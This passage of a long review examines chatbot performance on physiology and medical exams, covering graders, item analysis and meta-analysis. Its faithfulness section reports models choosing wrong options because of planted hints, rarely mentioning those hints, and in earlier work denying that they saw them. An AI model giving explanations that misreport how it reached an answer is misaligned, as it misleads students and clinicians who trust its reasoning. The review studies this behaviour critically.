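Prabhu, Prabhu and Holla (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot*, reported much higher scores when they tested the free version of ChatGPT, which they identify as GPT-4, and Microsoft's Copilot in January 2025. They used 50 vignettes from three commercial question banks, 25 on hormones and 25 on the heart and circulation. ChatGPT got 48 right and Copilot 47. Two physiologists rated each explanation from 1 (completely incorrect) to 3 (correct and adequate), and an explanation counted as "good" only if both gave it a 3.

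According to the text, each chatbot gave 46 good explanations, but the table of individual scores shows 46 for Copilot and only 45 for ChatGPT. Another table lists three of ChatGPT's explanations as accurate (the vignettes on an upper gastrointestinal bleed, mitral stenosis and lisinopril), although both graders gave them a 2, the score for explanations containing inaccurate information. The individual scores are probably more reliable, because they reproduce the reported correlation of 0.640 between the two chatbots. On those scores, 4 of the 95 right answers had a flawed explanation, a far smaller share than the one in six of the previous July. The newer models may well have given better explanations, but the questions and the graders also differed.

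The two graders discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, so their final scores match on all 100 explanations. The paper treats this match as a sign of strong reliability, but the final scores would match however often the graders had disagreed at first. Measuring their agreement would require the scores from before the discussion, which the paper doesn't report.

Both chatbots missed the same two questions, one on arrhythmia and one on hypothyroidism. The hypothyroidism question asked which laboratory value would fall after treatment. Both chose TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland, but the answer key listed cholesterol. The authors suggest that the chatbots favoured a direct hormonal relationship over a secondary effect on metabolism.

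When the thyroid gland itself fails, the pituitary releases more TSH to stimulate it, and blood cholesterol tends to rise. Thyroid hormone treatment lowers both, so both options would be true, and most doctors would name TSH first. The key makes sense if the patient's pituitary had failed, because TSH would not have been high to begin with. The paper doesn't print the question stem, so readers can't check whether the chatbots overlooked a clue or the key was wrong. Both graders gave both chatbots the lowest mark on this question, and if the key was wrong, they may have failed two sound explanations.

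### When teachers review explanations of their own questions

For *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions* (2025), Ch’en, Day and colleagues worked with eight course directors at a US medical school in August 2023. They took ten vignettes from each director's course and asked GPT-4 to answer them and explain every option. GPT-4 got 75 of the 80 right. The directors then reviewed the explanations of the questions they had written, which they were well placed to judge because they knew what each question was meant to test.

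The directors rated 62 of the 80 sets of explanations very accurate, 16 somewhat accurate and 2 somewhat inaccurate. They would have used 53 without changes, 16 with minor changes and 9 with major changes, and they rejected 2. In the abstract, the share needing little or no modification is 88.3%, but these counts give 86.3%. Most directors took four minutes or less to review a set. Those who had written such explanations by hand estimated that it took at least 10 minutes per question, and two of them estimated 30 or more.

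These results support GPT-4 as a drafting tool for teachers but are less informative about students using it alone. When GPT-4 got a question wrong, the researchers told it the right answer and had it try again, which a student usually has nobody to do. The directors still rated these second attempts lower than the explanations for questions GPT-4 had answered correctly the first time. Only one director graded each set, so there is no measure of agreement between graders, and directors may overlook faults in their own questions.

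### Correct but incomplete

Harder clinical questions show more clearly where the explanations fall short. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,524 difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA and 308 licensing-style questions from the study website Medbullets, all with explanations by experts. GPT-4 answered about two-thirds of the JAMA cases correctly.

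For 30 of the Medbullets questions, people with advanced degrees in medicine or healthcare rated explanations by GPT-4 and by PaLM 2, an older Google model. GPT-4 averaged 4.45 for correctness and 4.61 for relevance, but only 3.35 for completeness, which required justifying every option convincingly. PaLM 2 scored nearly as high for correctness and relevance, but 2.67 for completeness. The models' main weakness was failing to show why the other options were wrong. Chen and colleagues had given both models the right answer in advance, so the task was easier than the one a student would set them.

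A scale that mixes correctness and completeness would hide this pattern. *Pilot Study on Using Large Language Models for Educational Resource Development*, on a Japanese exam for radiological technologists, avoids the problem by separately checking the explanation of the right option, the explanations of the wrong options and the use of technical terms. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, also recommend separate scores, with more weight on the points that matter most for a patient's safety. They cite a study by Ismail and colleagues in which an unweighted average would have made the models look much safer than they were, because they satisfied 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria on a checklist but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones.

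For physiology students, the most useful addition to the grading would probably be a separate mark for false statements. Students have no reason to check a false statement that sounds right, whereas they can look up a missing point in a textbook.

### Language models as graders

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a set of 500 difficult medical questions, including some on anatomy and physiology, and had experts grade the reasoning of twelve models on them. The experts needed about 62 hours on average, while GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, did the same grading in 52 minutes for 80 cents.

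Older automatic methods grade explanations poorly. They mostly measure how closely an explanation resembles an expert's in wording or general meaning. Chen and colleagues compared eleven automatic scores, three of them from a language model acting as grader, with human ratings of GPT-4's explanations. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.32, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. All eleven scores correlated negatively with the human ratings of completeness, though with 30 questions most of these correlations could easily be due to chance. The model MedAlpaca ranked first on one of the scores, although it had only copied parts of the question.

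Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between human and automatic scores, but this does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' result. Kim and colleagues compared average scores across 22 models, which ranged from GPT-4 to small models that could hardly produce an explanation and were easy to tell apart by almost any measure. Chen and colleagues compared explanations by a single model, which is much harder. Kim's human and automatic scores were also both zero whenever the answer was wrong, so part of the correlation comes from the answers rather than the explanations. The human scores covered only 25 questions.

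Zhou and colleagues found that language models graded explanations much better when they could check them against correct reasoning that experts had written out step by step for every question. The grading model's scores then correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model had written the explanations. Without the experts' reasoning, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27, and the grading model's scores were far too high. It gave all twelve models between 0.82 and 0.91 out of 1, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Even with the experts' reasoning, three very small grading models gave much higher scores than the larger ones.

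This is encouraging for physiology teachers, who often write a model answer anyway. Jiang and colleagues caution that a grader's scores can correlate with the experts' scores without agreeing with them. If a grader gave every explanation 20 points too many, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the experts' scores.

A language model used as a grader may also share the faults of the model it grades. If both learned from similar text, both may repeat the same false statement about the kidney, and the grader will mark it correct. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found that 27 of 49 healthcare studies used only OpenAI's GPT models as graders. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and 36 did not test for bias. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues, which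 showed that language models tend to favour longer answers and their own. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) adds that a grader's preference for its own answers can distort a comparison between models even when overall agreement with humans looks high. A GPT model would therefore be a poor choice to grade ChatGPT against Claude.

Some disagreement between models and experts is unavoidable, since experts also disagree with each other. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 between models and humans on structured tasks such as clinical documentation, but 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. In one of the reasoning studies, a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed among themselves (0.47 against 0.43). *AI Consilium* (2026) cites less favourable results, including a comparison of five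 grading models in which even the best model matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a grading model against physicians separately for each criterion. For instance, a model might reliably spot a missing distractor but not a false mechanism.

### Does the explanation show how the model chose?

So far the graders have asked whether an explanation is true and complete. An explanation can be both without being faithful, the term researchers use for one that reflects what led the model to its answer. For example, a model might recognise a question, recall the answer, and then write a textbook account of the physiology to go with it.

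For a student who wants to learn the mechanism, it hardly matters whether the model's answer depended on the reasoning in its explanation, as long as the explanation is correct. It matters more to someone who reads the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer, as a doctor might, because sound reasoning is good evidence for the answer only if the answer depended on it.

One way to test for faithfulness is to remove a fact that the model cited and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the fact may not have mattered. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with six models on 150 MedQA questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23% of the time, and less often for right answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

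A more innocent explanation is that a good vignette usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who relied on all of them would keep the same answer if one were removed. Models get more of the easy questions right, and those tend to have the clearest clues. But an unsure model may change its answer simply because it was asked again, and the test counts that change as evidence that the removed concept mattered. The paper's own example points to this problem. It credits "DiGeorge syndrome" with driving an answer, but according to its summary of the case, the model inferred that diagnosis, so there was nothing in the case to remove. Repeating the unchanged question and subtracting the changes that occurred anyway would have helped to separate the two effects.

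Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on 100 MedQA questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, and the researchers blacked out one quotation at a time. About 10% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers acknowledge that this is a lower limit, because removing one quotation at a time can't show the effect of removing several together.

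They also say that removing steps helped the models more often than it hurt them, but their figures don't support this, since average accuracy fell slightly for all three models. They compared the percentage of wrong answers that became right with the percentage of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT-5 started with only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so even if a higher percentage of its wrong answers changed, it can easily have lost more right answers than it gained.

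Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 then chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, so the hint had plainly changed the answers. Yet it almost never appeared in the explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini, and it appeared in only about half of Claude's. The automated search for mentions may have missed some subtle ones, but probably not enough to explain such a low rate. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work outside medicine in which models even denied seeing a hint they had used.

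A student could easily give such a hint by accident, for example by writing "I think it's C, can you explain why?" If C is wrong, the chatbot may still agree and write a fluent physiological argument for it without mentioning the student's suggestion. Asking the question first and mentioning C only afterwards would be safer.

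## Chatbots and medical students on the same exam

Chatbot scores are easier to interpret when students have answered the same questions, because the students' results provide a comparison and show how hard each question was and whether its answer key looks correct. In 2023, Agarwal's group suggested that their conceptual questions were harder than other people's, but they had no student answers to test this. For their 2025 study of blood physiology, they used 40 questions that 75 first-year students at an Indian medical college had already answered in a class test.

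### Item analysis

The students sat the test in December 2023, with 40 minutes for 40 four-option questions. They averaged 25 right (62.5%), and their scores ranged from 14 to 35. Agarwal and colleagues took the 20 highest and 20 lowest scorers, about 27% of the class at each end, and counted how many in each group got each question right. H is the count in the top group, L is the count in the bottom group, and N is the 40 students in both groups:

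difficulty index = 100 × (H + L) / N

discrimination index = 2 × (H − L) / N

A high difficulty index means an easy question. The authors consider 30% to 70% acceptable. The discrimination index is 1 if every strong student and no weak student gets the question right, and 0 if the two groups do equally well. The authors consider 0.35 or more excellent and 0.20 or less poor. A negative value means that the weak students did better, often because the answer key is wrong.

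One question was which cells depend most for their development on erythropoietin, the hormone that drives red cell production. Its published indices, 42.5% and 0.65, mean that 15 of the 20 strong students but only 2 of the 20 weak students answered it correctly.

Distractor effectiveness is the share of a question's wrong options that at least 5% of students chose. An option that almost nobody picks makes the question easier without testing anything. Of the 120 distractors in this test, 86 met the 5% threshold.

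The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, describes the test as a whole. It measures how far the students who do well on some questions also do well on the others:

KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

Here k is the number of questions, p is the share of students who get a given question right, and Σ means the sum over all questions. If students' results on different questions were unrelated, the variance of their total scores would equal that sum, and KR-20 would be 0. The published mean and spread of the difficulty index imply a sum of about 7.7, so the total scores would in that case have had a standard deviation of about 2.8 marks. The actual standard deviation was 6.0, which is a variance of 36. The formula gives about 0.81, close to the published 0.804 and just above the usual threshold for good reliability.

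The test as a whole therefore separated strong students from weak ones well. Nine of the 40 questions had poor discrimination, but the authors still included them in the chatbots' test.

### Six chatbots on blood physiology

On 19 March 2025, three people used Android phones to upload the questions to six free chatbots. They gave each chatbot all 40 questions in a single file and asked it to list the answers by number and letter. They told the chatbots that explanations were not needed, so the study measured only which options the chatbots chose.

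| Chatbot | Average accuracy | Right for all three users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 93% |
| Grok 3 beta | 93% | 93% |
| ChatGPT | 91% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 88% |
| Le Chat | 79% | 70% |

The best student scored 87.5%, and the only chatbot that scored lower was Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. Le Chat also had the largest gap between the two columns, because it answered several questions correctly for some users and incorrectly for others.

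The authors call Claude the best performer but ran no statistical test between the chatbots. Claude's 38 right answers have a 95% Wilson interval of about 83% to 99%, and its lead over DeepSeek and Grok was at most one question, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead over Le Chat is less likely to be due to chance. In the published results, Claude missed the same two questions every time, and Le Chat also missed one of them. For each of the three users, Le Chat therefore got at most one question right that Claude got wrong, and McNemar's test favours Claude at the 5% level whether that number was one or zero.

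The five stronger chatbots tended to fail on the same questions. In 17 cases, one of them missed a question for at least one of the three users, and 12 of those cases involved the same three questions, which the paper prints.

Only Gemini got the erythropoietin question right for all three users. The question had appeared in an Indian postgraduate entrance exam a few years earlier. The authors suggest that students or teachers had searched for it on Google and that Gemini could draw on Google's search data, but this is a guess. The other five chatbots failed on the question even though it had been public for years, so earlier publication was evidently not enough for them to answer it.

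Another question has a negative stem, asking which clotting factor's deficiency will not increase "both" of two clotting times. The correct answer is factor VIII, because its deficiency lengthens only one of the times, while a deficiency of any of the other three factors lengthens both. A reader who takes the stem to mean that neither time increases will find no correct option. Most students evidently understood the question, since 30 of the 40 in the top and bottom groups got it right. Only Claude and Grok answered correctly for all three users.

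### The anaemia question

All six chatbots got the third question wrong for every user. The task is to choose the most likely diagnosis for an adult man with anaemia from his blood results. He has 2 million red cells per cubic millimetre, a haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) of 30% and 9.3 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre. The options are iron deficiency, folic acid deficiency, thalassaemia and sideroblastic anaemia.

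The answer depends on the size of the cells. Dividing the volume of all the red cells by their number gives the average volume of one cell. With the haematocrit as a percentage and the count in millions, a factor of 10 puts the result in femtolitres:

30 / 2 × 10 = 150 femtolitres

A normal red cell measures about 80 to 100 femtolitres, so these cells are very large. Cells need folic acid to make DNA. Without enough of it, the cells that develop into red cells keep growing but divide too late, and they end up too big. Iron deficiency makes red cells small and pale because they can't make enough haemoglobin. This man's cells each hold about 46 picograms of haemoglobin (9.3 / 2 × 10), well above the normal 30 or so. Folic acid deficiency, the answer in the key, is the only option that fits well.

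All six chatbots answered "iron deficiency". According to the published indices, 14 of the 20 strong students and 9 of the 20 weak students got the question right, so it was moderately difficult for the class. The strong students did better, which suggests that the answer key is correct.

Agarwal and colleagues connect the failure with earlier research in which chatbots did worse on hypothetical biology questions than on realistic ones. The case is not very realistic, because a cell volume of 150 femtolitres is high even for folate deficiency. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for only a list of letters, and iron deficiency, the most common cause of anaemia, is the obvious guess without the calculation. A chatbot that wrote out the division first might well have found the right answer. Repeating the question and asking for the working would have tested this.

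### Written answers

Students also answer some questions in their own words, and on these the comparison with chatbots is less one-sided. ChatGPT-3.5 only roughly matched the median student on the essays that Mondal and colleagues gave it, and its total was just above the pass mark of 50%. It did worse than the median student on the first long question (4.5 marks out of 8, compared with 6) and better on the second (4 out of 7, compared with 3).

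Prabhu, George and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT as an Assessment Tool for Medical Physiology Exams*, ran a much larger test at a Malaysian medical college. They gave GPT-4-turbo 120 multiple-choice questions and 48 short written questions from the four "block" exams that cover the first-year course. The 75 students in the comparison had sat the same questions between April 2023 and March 2024. Two experienced physiology teachers marked the written answers out of 5. The table adds up the published marks:

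| Block | Multiple choice, ChatGPT | Multiple choice, student mean | Written, ChatGPT | Written, student mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basics, blood, nerve, muscle | 26 | 17.9 | 50.75 | 27.4 |
| 2: heart, breathing, gut | 23 | 14.9 | 47 | 32.9 |
| 3: hormones, reproduction, kidneys | 23 | 21.1 | 47 | 40.4 |
| 4: nervous system, senses | 22 | 20.8 | 39.5 | 39.3 |
| All four | 94 of 120 | 74.6 | 184.25 of 240 | 140.0 |

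ChatGPT led the students by 23 marks on the written questions in block 1 and was level with them in block 4. About half of this change came from a rise in the students' marks, and the rest from a fall in ChatGPT's. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the students were still adjusting from school in block 1, and they mention extra teaching for struggling students in block 4. A chatbot's lead over a class therefore depends a good deal on when in the year the class sits the exam.

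ChatGPT scored significantly higher on 36 of the 48 written questions, the students scored higher on 7, and there was no clear difference on 5. These counts slightly overstate ChatGPT's advantage, because the median student had the same mark as ChatGPT on five of the 36 questions. On three of those five, both had full marks, so the students could not have scored higher than ChatGPT.

The low marks are more interesting. ChatGPT scored less than half marks on four written questions, three of them on the nervous system:

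- Control of the concentration of the body fluids: 0.5, against a student mean of 3.5
- Circulation and drainage of the fluid around the brain: 1, against 4.7
- A case on the pain pathway: 0, against 3.6
- A case on a spinal cord injury: 1.5, against 2.9

On the other nine questions in block 4, ChatGPT led by 37 marks to 28.

The first of these answers covered how the body controls the volume of fluid outside the cells, but the case was about the fluid's osmolarity, the concentration of dissolved particles. The body corrects osmolarity mainly through thirst and the hormone that makes the kidneys save water, and volume mainly through the amount of salt it keeps. The two systems overlap, and students confuse them too. The answer about brain fluid covered where the fluid forms and where the blood reabsorbs it, but left out the route through the chambers of the brain and the openings between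 them. Its content may well have been correct, but it got only one mark out of five because it was graded against the key. Students who had attended the lectures had a better idea of what the key required than ChatGPT, which had only the question's five-mark value as a guide.

The authors attribute the low marks in block 4 to difficulty with critical thinking and problem-solving. That could explain the two cases, but they describe the brain fluid question as a test of recall. They also mention possible bias by the markers, and they don't report hiding which answers came from ChatGPT. In the earlier Indian study, the ChatGPT answers were at least handwritten.

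Two smaller comparisons also favour ChatGPT. Subramani, Jaleel and Krishna Mohan (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT in medical physiology university examination*, found that ChatGPT got 17 of 20 multiple-choice questions right, or 85%. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is about 64% to 95%. Soulage, Van Coppenolle and Guebre-Egziabher (2024), in *The conversational AI "ChatGPT" outperforms medical students on a physiology university examination*, compared 41 ChatGPT answers with the results of 24 students in Lyon. The median was 75% for ChatGPT and 56% for the students, seven of whom failed.

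The P value below 0.001 in the Lyon study shows that ChatGPT's usual result on this exam was better than these students' results. But the 41 answers all came from one chatbot, so they aren't equivalent to 41 candidates. The Indian essay comparison has the same problem, because its statistical test compared five teachers' marks for a single ChatGPT paper with the marks of 125 students. Soulage and colleagues' practical conclusion, that a student who takes the exam online can easily cheat, doesn't depend on the statistics.

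### Which students?

The most lopsided comparison comes from the German Progress Test Medicine, which about 12,000 students at 19 universities take repeatedly during their studies. It has 200 multiple-choice questions at the level of a graduating doctor and is meant to show students how their knowledge grows. In February and March 2025, Meyer, Karay and colleagues gave one edition to three chatbots (*Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, 2025). DeepSeek-R1 got 96% right, Gemini 94% and ChatGPT 92.5%, while the students averaged 35%.

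The 35% average includes students who have barely started medical school, so it isn't the score of a typical graduate. *ChatGPT in medical school* (Friederichs, Friederichs and März, 2023) compared an earlier ChatGPT with students in each year separately. ChatGPT answered about two-thirds of a progress test correctly, which was better than almost everyone in the first three years and about as well as students from the fourth year onwards. A similar breakdown for the 2025 chatbots would be much more informative than the overall average. The test they took is also a weak measure of physiology knowledge, since only 23 of its 200 questions were preclinical. DeepSeek got all 23 right, ChatGPT 22 and Gemini 20.

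DeepSeek and ChatGPT both missed a question about a case of morning stiffness and enlarged finger joints, including the joints nearest the fingertips, without redness or swelling. They answered arthrosis, the German term for osteoarthritis, which was not among the options. The answer marked as correct was rheumatoid arthritis. Osteoarthritis fits the case better as Meyer and colleagues summarise it, because rheumatoid arthritis usually spares the joints nearest the fingertips. A student would have noticed that osteoarthritis wasn't listed and picked the nearest option. The chatbots lost the mark because they gave an answer that wasn't offered, though their medical reasoning may have been sound.

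Course exams allow a fairer comparison, since the students have just studied the material. In *When AI models take the exam*, Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots the final exams of four clinical courses at a Spanish university. The chatbots averaged 8.75 out of 10 and the students 5.76. The best students were still competitive in some courses. In respiratory medicine, the top student scored 8.70, higher than every chatbot except OpenAI's o1 (9.04).

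Wrong answers lost a quarter or a third of a mark on these exams. The prompt told the chatbots to leave a question blank if unsure, but they answered every question. On a four-option question, a blind guess gains about 0.06 of a mark on average when the penalty is a quarter, and breaks even when it is a third. The scoring therefore gave the chatbots no reason to leave blanks. Answering everything doesn't show that they were overconfident, and the exam can't show whether they recognise when they don't know an answer.

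### Are the same questions hard for both?

Agarwal and colleagues found no significant correlation between a question's difficulty for their students and the chatbots' success on it. They conclude that chatbots answer easy and hard questions about equally well. If there were such a correlation, teachers could use students' results to predict which questions a chatbot would get wrong.

Larger studies have found otherwise. In *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*, Knoedler, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT-3.5 2,377 questions from the AMBOSS question bank in June 2023 and sorted them by how often the bank's human users got them right. ChatGPT tended to do worse on questions that people found harder (the correlation between difficulty and its success was −0.306).

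| Difficulty for human users | Users | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 87.0% | 79.9% |
| Easy | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| Intermediate | 50.9% | 46.2% |
| Difficult | 33.4% | 34.8% |
| Very difficult | 16.3% | 25.9% |

The Indian test was too small to rule out a relationship of this strength. With 40 questions, a correlation must reach about 0.31 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the true value were 0.306, a study of that size would fail to detect it about half the time. The five stronger chatbots also made so few mistakes that there was little variation for difficulty to explain.

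Kaewboonlert, Poontananggul and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models*, found that all four chatbots they tested in January 2024 were more likely to answer a question correctly when more students had done so. They used 282 basic-science questions that third-year students in Thailand had answered. GPT-4 got 89% right and GPT-3.5 got 67%. GPT-4's reported odds ratio of 90 compares a question that every student gets right with one that no student gets right. For a more realistic difference of 10 percentage points in the students' success, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 1.6 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 made only 31 mistakes, and the 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from 4 to almost 1,900, so there is no good evidence that difficulty affected it more than GPT-3.5.

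Newer models still do worse on harder questions. *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures* (Kirchberger, 2026) tested GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash in November 2025 on 316 questions from a German licensing exam. Each model got 91.5% right overall and 98.9% right on the easiest questions, but on the hardest, GPT-5 Instant got 78% and Gemini 81%. Each made 27 mistakes, 16 of them on the same questions. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only two or three. GPT-5 Thinking, a slower model from the same company as GPT-5 Instant, then corrected 13 of GPT-5 Instant's 27 errors, but accuracy was still lower on the harder questions.

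Rare facts probably explain part of this. Few students learn a fact that few textbooks mention, and such a fact also appears less often in a model's training text. Knoedler and colleagues argue more broadly that a model trained on human writing acquires the same areas of difficulty as humans. Questions that need several steps of reasoning also give both students and models more chances to make a mistake.

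The agreement is loose, however. In the AMBOSS data, ChatGPT did worse than people on the easiest questions and better on the hardest. *Education Research*, a comparison with students on a master's course in multiple sclerosis, shows the same pattern. The students got 96% of the easy questions right, while the three AI systems got 82% to 91%. On the five hard questions, the students averaged 24%, and each system was right on most of the ones it answered.

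Sorting the questions by human results would produce this pattern even if chatbots had no special talent for hard questions. The "very difficult" group is defined as the questions on which people did worst. Any test-taker whose weaknesses differ somewhat from theirs will look better by comparison on those questions, and worse on the ones where people did best. If the same questions were sorted by ChatGPT's results instead, people would look good on the hard ones.

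### What an exam assumes about the person taking it

A physiology exam covers a tiny part of what a student should know. Someone who can explain why fast, deep breathing makes the blood more alkaline can almost certainly explain why holding one's breath makes it more acidic, so an examiner asks about one and assumes the student understands the other. Examiners base this assumption on long experience of how people learn and make mistakes, and they have much less experience with chatbots.

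Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the difficulty in terms of measurement theory. A test score means the same thing in two groups only if the test has measurement invariance:

F(answers | ability, group) = F(answers | ability)

F is the probability distribution of the answers. Test-takers of equal ability should have the same chance of giving any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check this before they compare, say, native and non-native speakers of a language. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait without the same check.

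The anaemia question suggests that the check might fail in physiology. Five of the chatbots scored at least as high on the whole test as the best student in the class. Yet none of the chatbots got this question right, while 14 of the 20 strongest students did. One question is weak evidence, especially as the chatbots tend to get the same questions wrong. But it shows why the item analysis can't establish that the test is sound when chatbots take it. The discrimination indices and the KR-20 of 0.804 describe how the students' answers to different questions were correlated, and the chatbots' answers may be correlated differently.

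*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions about a concept that no person who misunderstands it could answer entirely correctly. A good exam is built from such sets, and it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, they may pass the keystone questions and still fail elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

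The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time to edit one correctly. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept, compared with 50% for guessing.

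These models are now old, and none of the concepts came from physiology. The experiment also treats a correct definition as proof that a person understands, which physiology teachers may doubt. Many students can recite the definition of homeostasis but can't say what happens to blood pressure after a haemorrhage. Conceptual questions are a better test of understanding than definitions, and the models might have shown a smaller gap if the experiment had started with them. These objections don't change the logical point that whether passing an exam implies understanding depends on which mistakes the test-taker is capable of making, and we have to test chatbots to find out which mistakes those are.

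Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should do about as well on other questions from the same source. This narrower conclusion is enough to justify the worry about cheating in online exams.

Comparing mistakes would help show how closely chatbots resemble students. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends comparing the error patterns of people and models, since equal scores can come from different ways of solving a problem. Agarwal and colleagues have already published much of the material needed to do this for blood physiology, including every question, the chatbots' answers and the item analysis. On the anaemia question, for instance, each of the three wrong options attracted at least 5% of the students, while all the chatbots chose the same wrong option. If chatbots usually picked the wrong option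 that weaker students chose most often, it would be more reasonable to interpret their scores as one interprets a student's.

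## Pooled results and rankings of systems over time

Two small tests of the same chatbot can give very different results. In 2023, ChatGPT got 26 of 55 physiology questions right in Agarwal's head-to-head test and 17 of 20 in the university exam that Subramani and colleagues gave it. Researchers use meta-analysis to average many such results and look for reasons they differ.

### How the averaging works

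The usual method first converts each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(right / wrong)

Percentages bunch up near 100%, whereas log-odds have no upper limit, which makes them easier to average. Their sampling variance is roughly

variance = 1/right + 1/wrong

The variance is 0.07 for the 55-question test and 0.39 for the 20-question exam. If ChatGPT were equally accurate on both kinds of question, each test should be weighted by 1/variance. The longer test would then have more than five times the weight of the shorter one, and the combined accuracy would be about 54%.

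The two tests probably differed in difficulty, though. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this by assuming that each study has its own true accuracy, and it estimates how widely those accuracies spread around their average. The spread, written τ² (tau squared), goes into the weights:

weight = 1 / (variance + τ²)

For these two tests, the between-study variance τ² is about 1.5, much larger than either sampling variance, so they get almost equal weight and the combined accuracy rises to 67%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 93%. When results are this far apart, a useful average requires far more than two studies.

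### Forty-one studies of basic medical science

*The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) pooled 207 results from 41 studies of basic medical subjects and the first step of the US licensing exam. Eight of the studies included physiology. The tests ranged from 5 to 2,377 questions, with a median of 31. The analysis included only chatbots' first attempts at text questions in English.

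| Systems | Pooled accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 59% | 54% to 64% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 78% to 85% |
| GPT-4o to o1 (OpenAI) | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| Claude 3 to 3.7 | 86% | 82% to 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86% | 78% to 90% |
| Gemini | 76% | 68% to 82% |
| Copilot | 69% | 54% to 81% |

These intervals show the uncertainty in the average across studies, so GPT-4 could easily score outside 78% to 85% on a new exam. In physiology, Cheverko and colleagues found published scores of 50% to 92% for GPT-4 and 47% to 80% for GPT-3.5.

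The highest and lowest figures in those ranges come from small tests. The 80% is 8 correct answers out of 10 in *ChatGPT Knowledge Evaluation in Basic and Clinical Medical Sciences*, where the results table misprints it as 70%. The 47% matches Agarwal's 55-question test, although the meta-analysis cites the same group's later blood physiology study for it. GPT-4's 92% probably comes from the 25 physiology questions in *ChatGPT’s Response Consistency* (Funk, Hoch and colleagues, 2024).

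The strangest result is GPT-4's 50%. In *ChatGPT-4 Omni Performance in USMLE Disciplines and Clinical Skills*, Bicknell, Butler and colleagues (2024) gave three OpenAI models the same 24 physiology questions. GPT-3.5 got 13 right, GPT-4 got 12 and GPT-4o got 20. GPT-4 scored 80% on all the preclinical questions, and a system with that accuracy would get 12 or fewer out of 24 only about once in a thousand tries. Either these questions were unusually hard for GPT-4 or the count is wrong. The paper does contain an impossible figure elsewhere. It reports that GPT-3.5 scored 65.2% on diagnosis, 57.9% on treatment and 70.5% on the two together, but a combined score must fall between the two separate ones. In *Advancing medical AI*, GPT-4 scored 92% and GPT-3.5 scored 56% on the physiology questions in Taiwan's licensing exam.

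The text of the meta-analysis doesn't state a pooled figure for physiology. The models from GPT-4 to o1, taken together, averaged 75% in pathology and 83% to 87% in the other five disciplines, so their physiology average must be in that higher range. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the text reports 65% or below in every discipline but also 83% in anatomy, so one of those figures is wrong.

Cheverko and colleagues suggest that chatbots score lower on pathology because it relies on images that text can't replace. The evidence that pathology is harder for chatbots is weak. The P value is 0.04, and pathology was singled out only because it had the lowest score of the six subjects. In Taiwan, GPT-4 scored higher on pathology (96%) than on physiology.

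### Six times the odds

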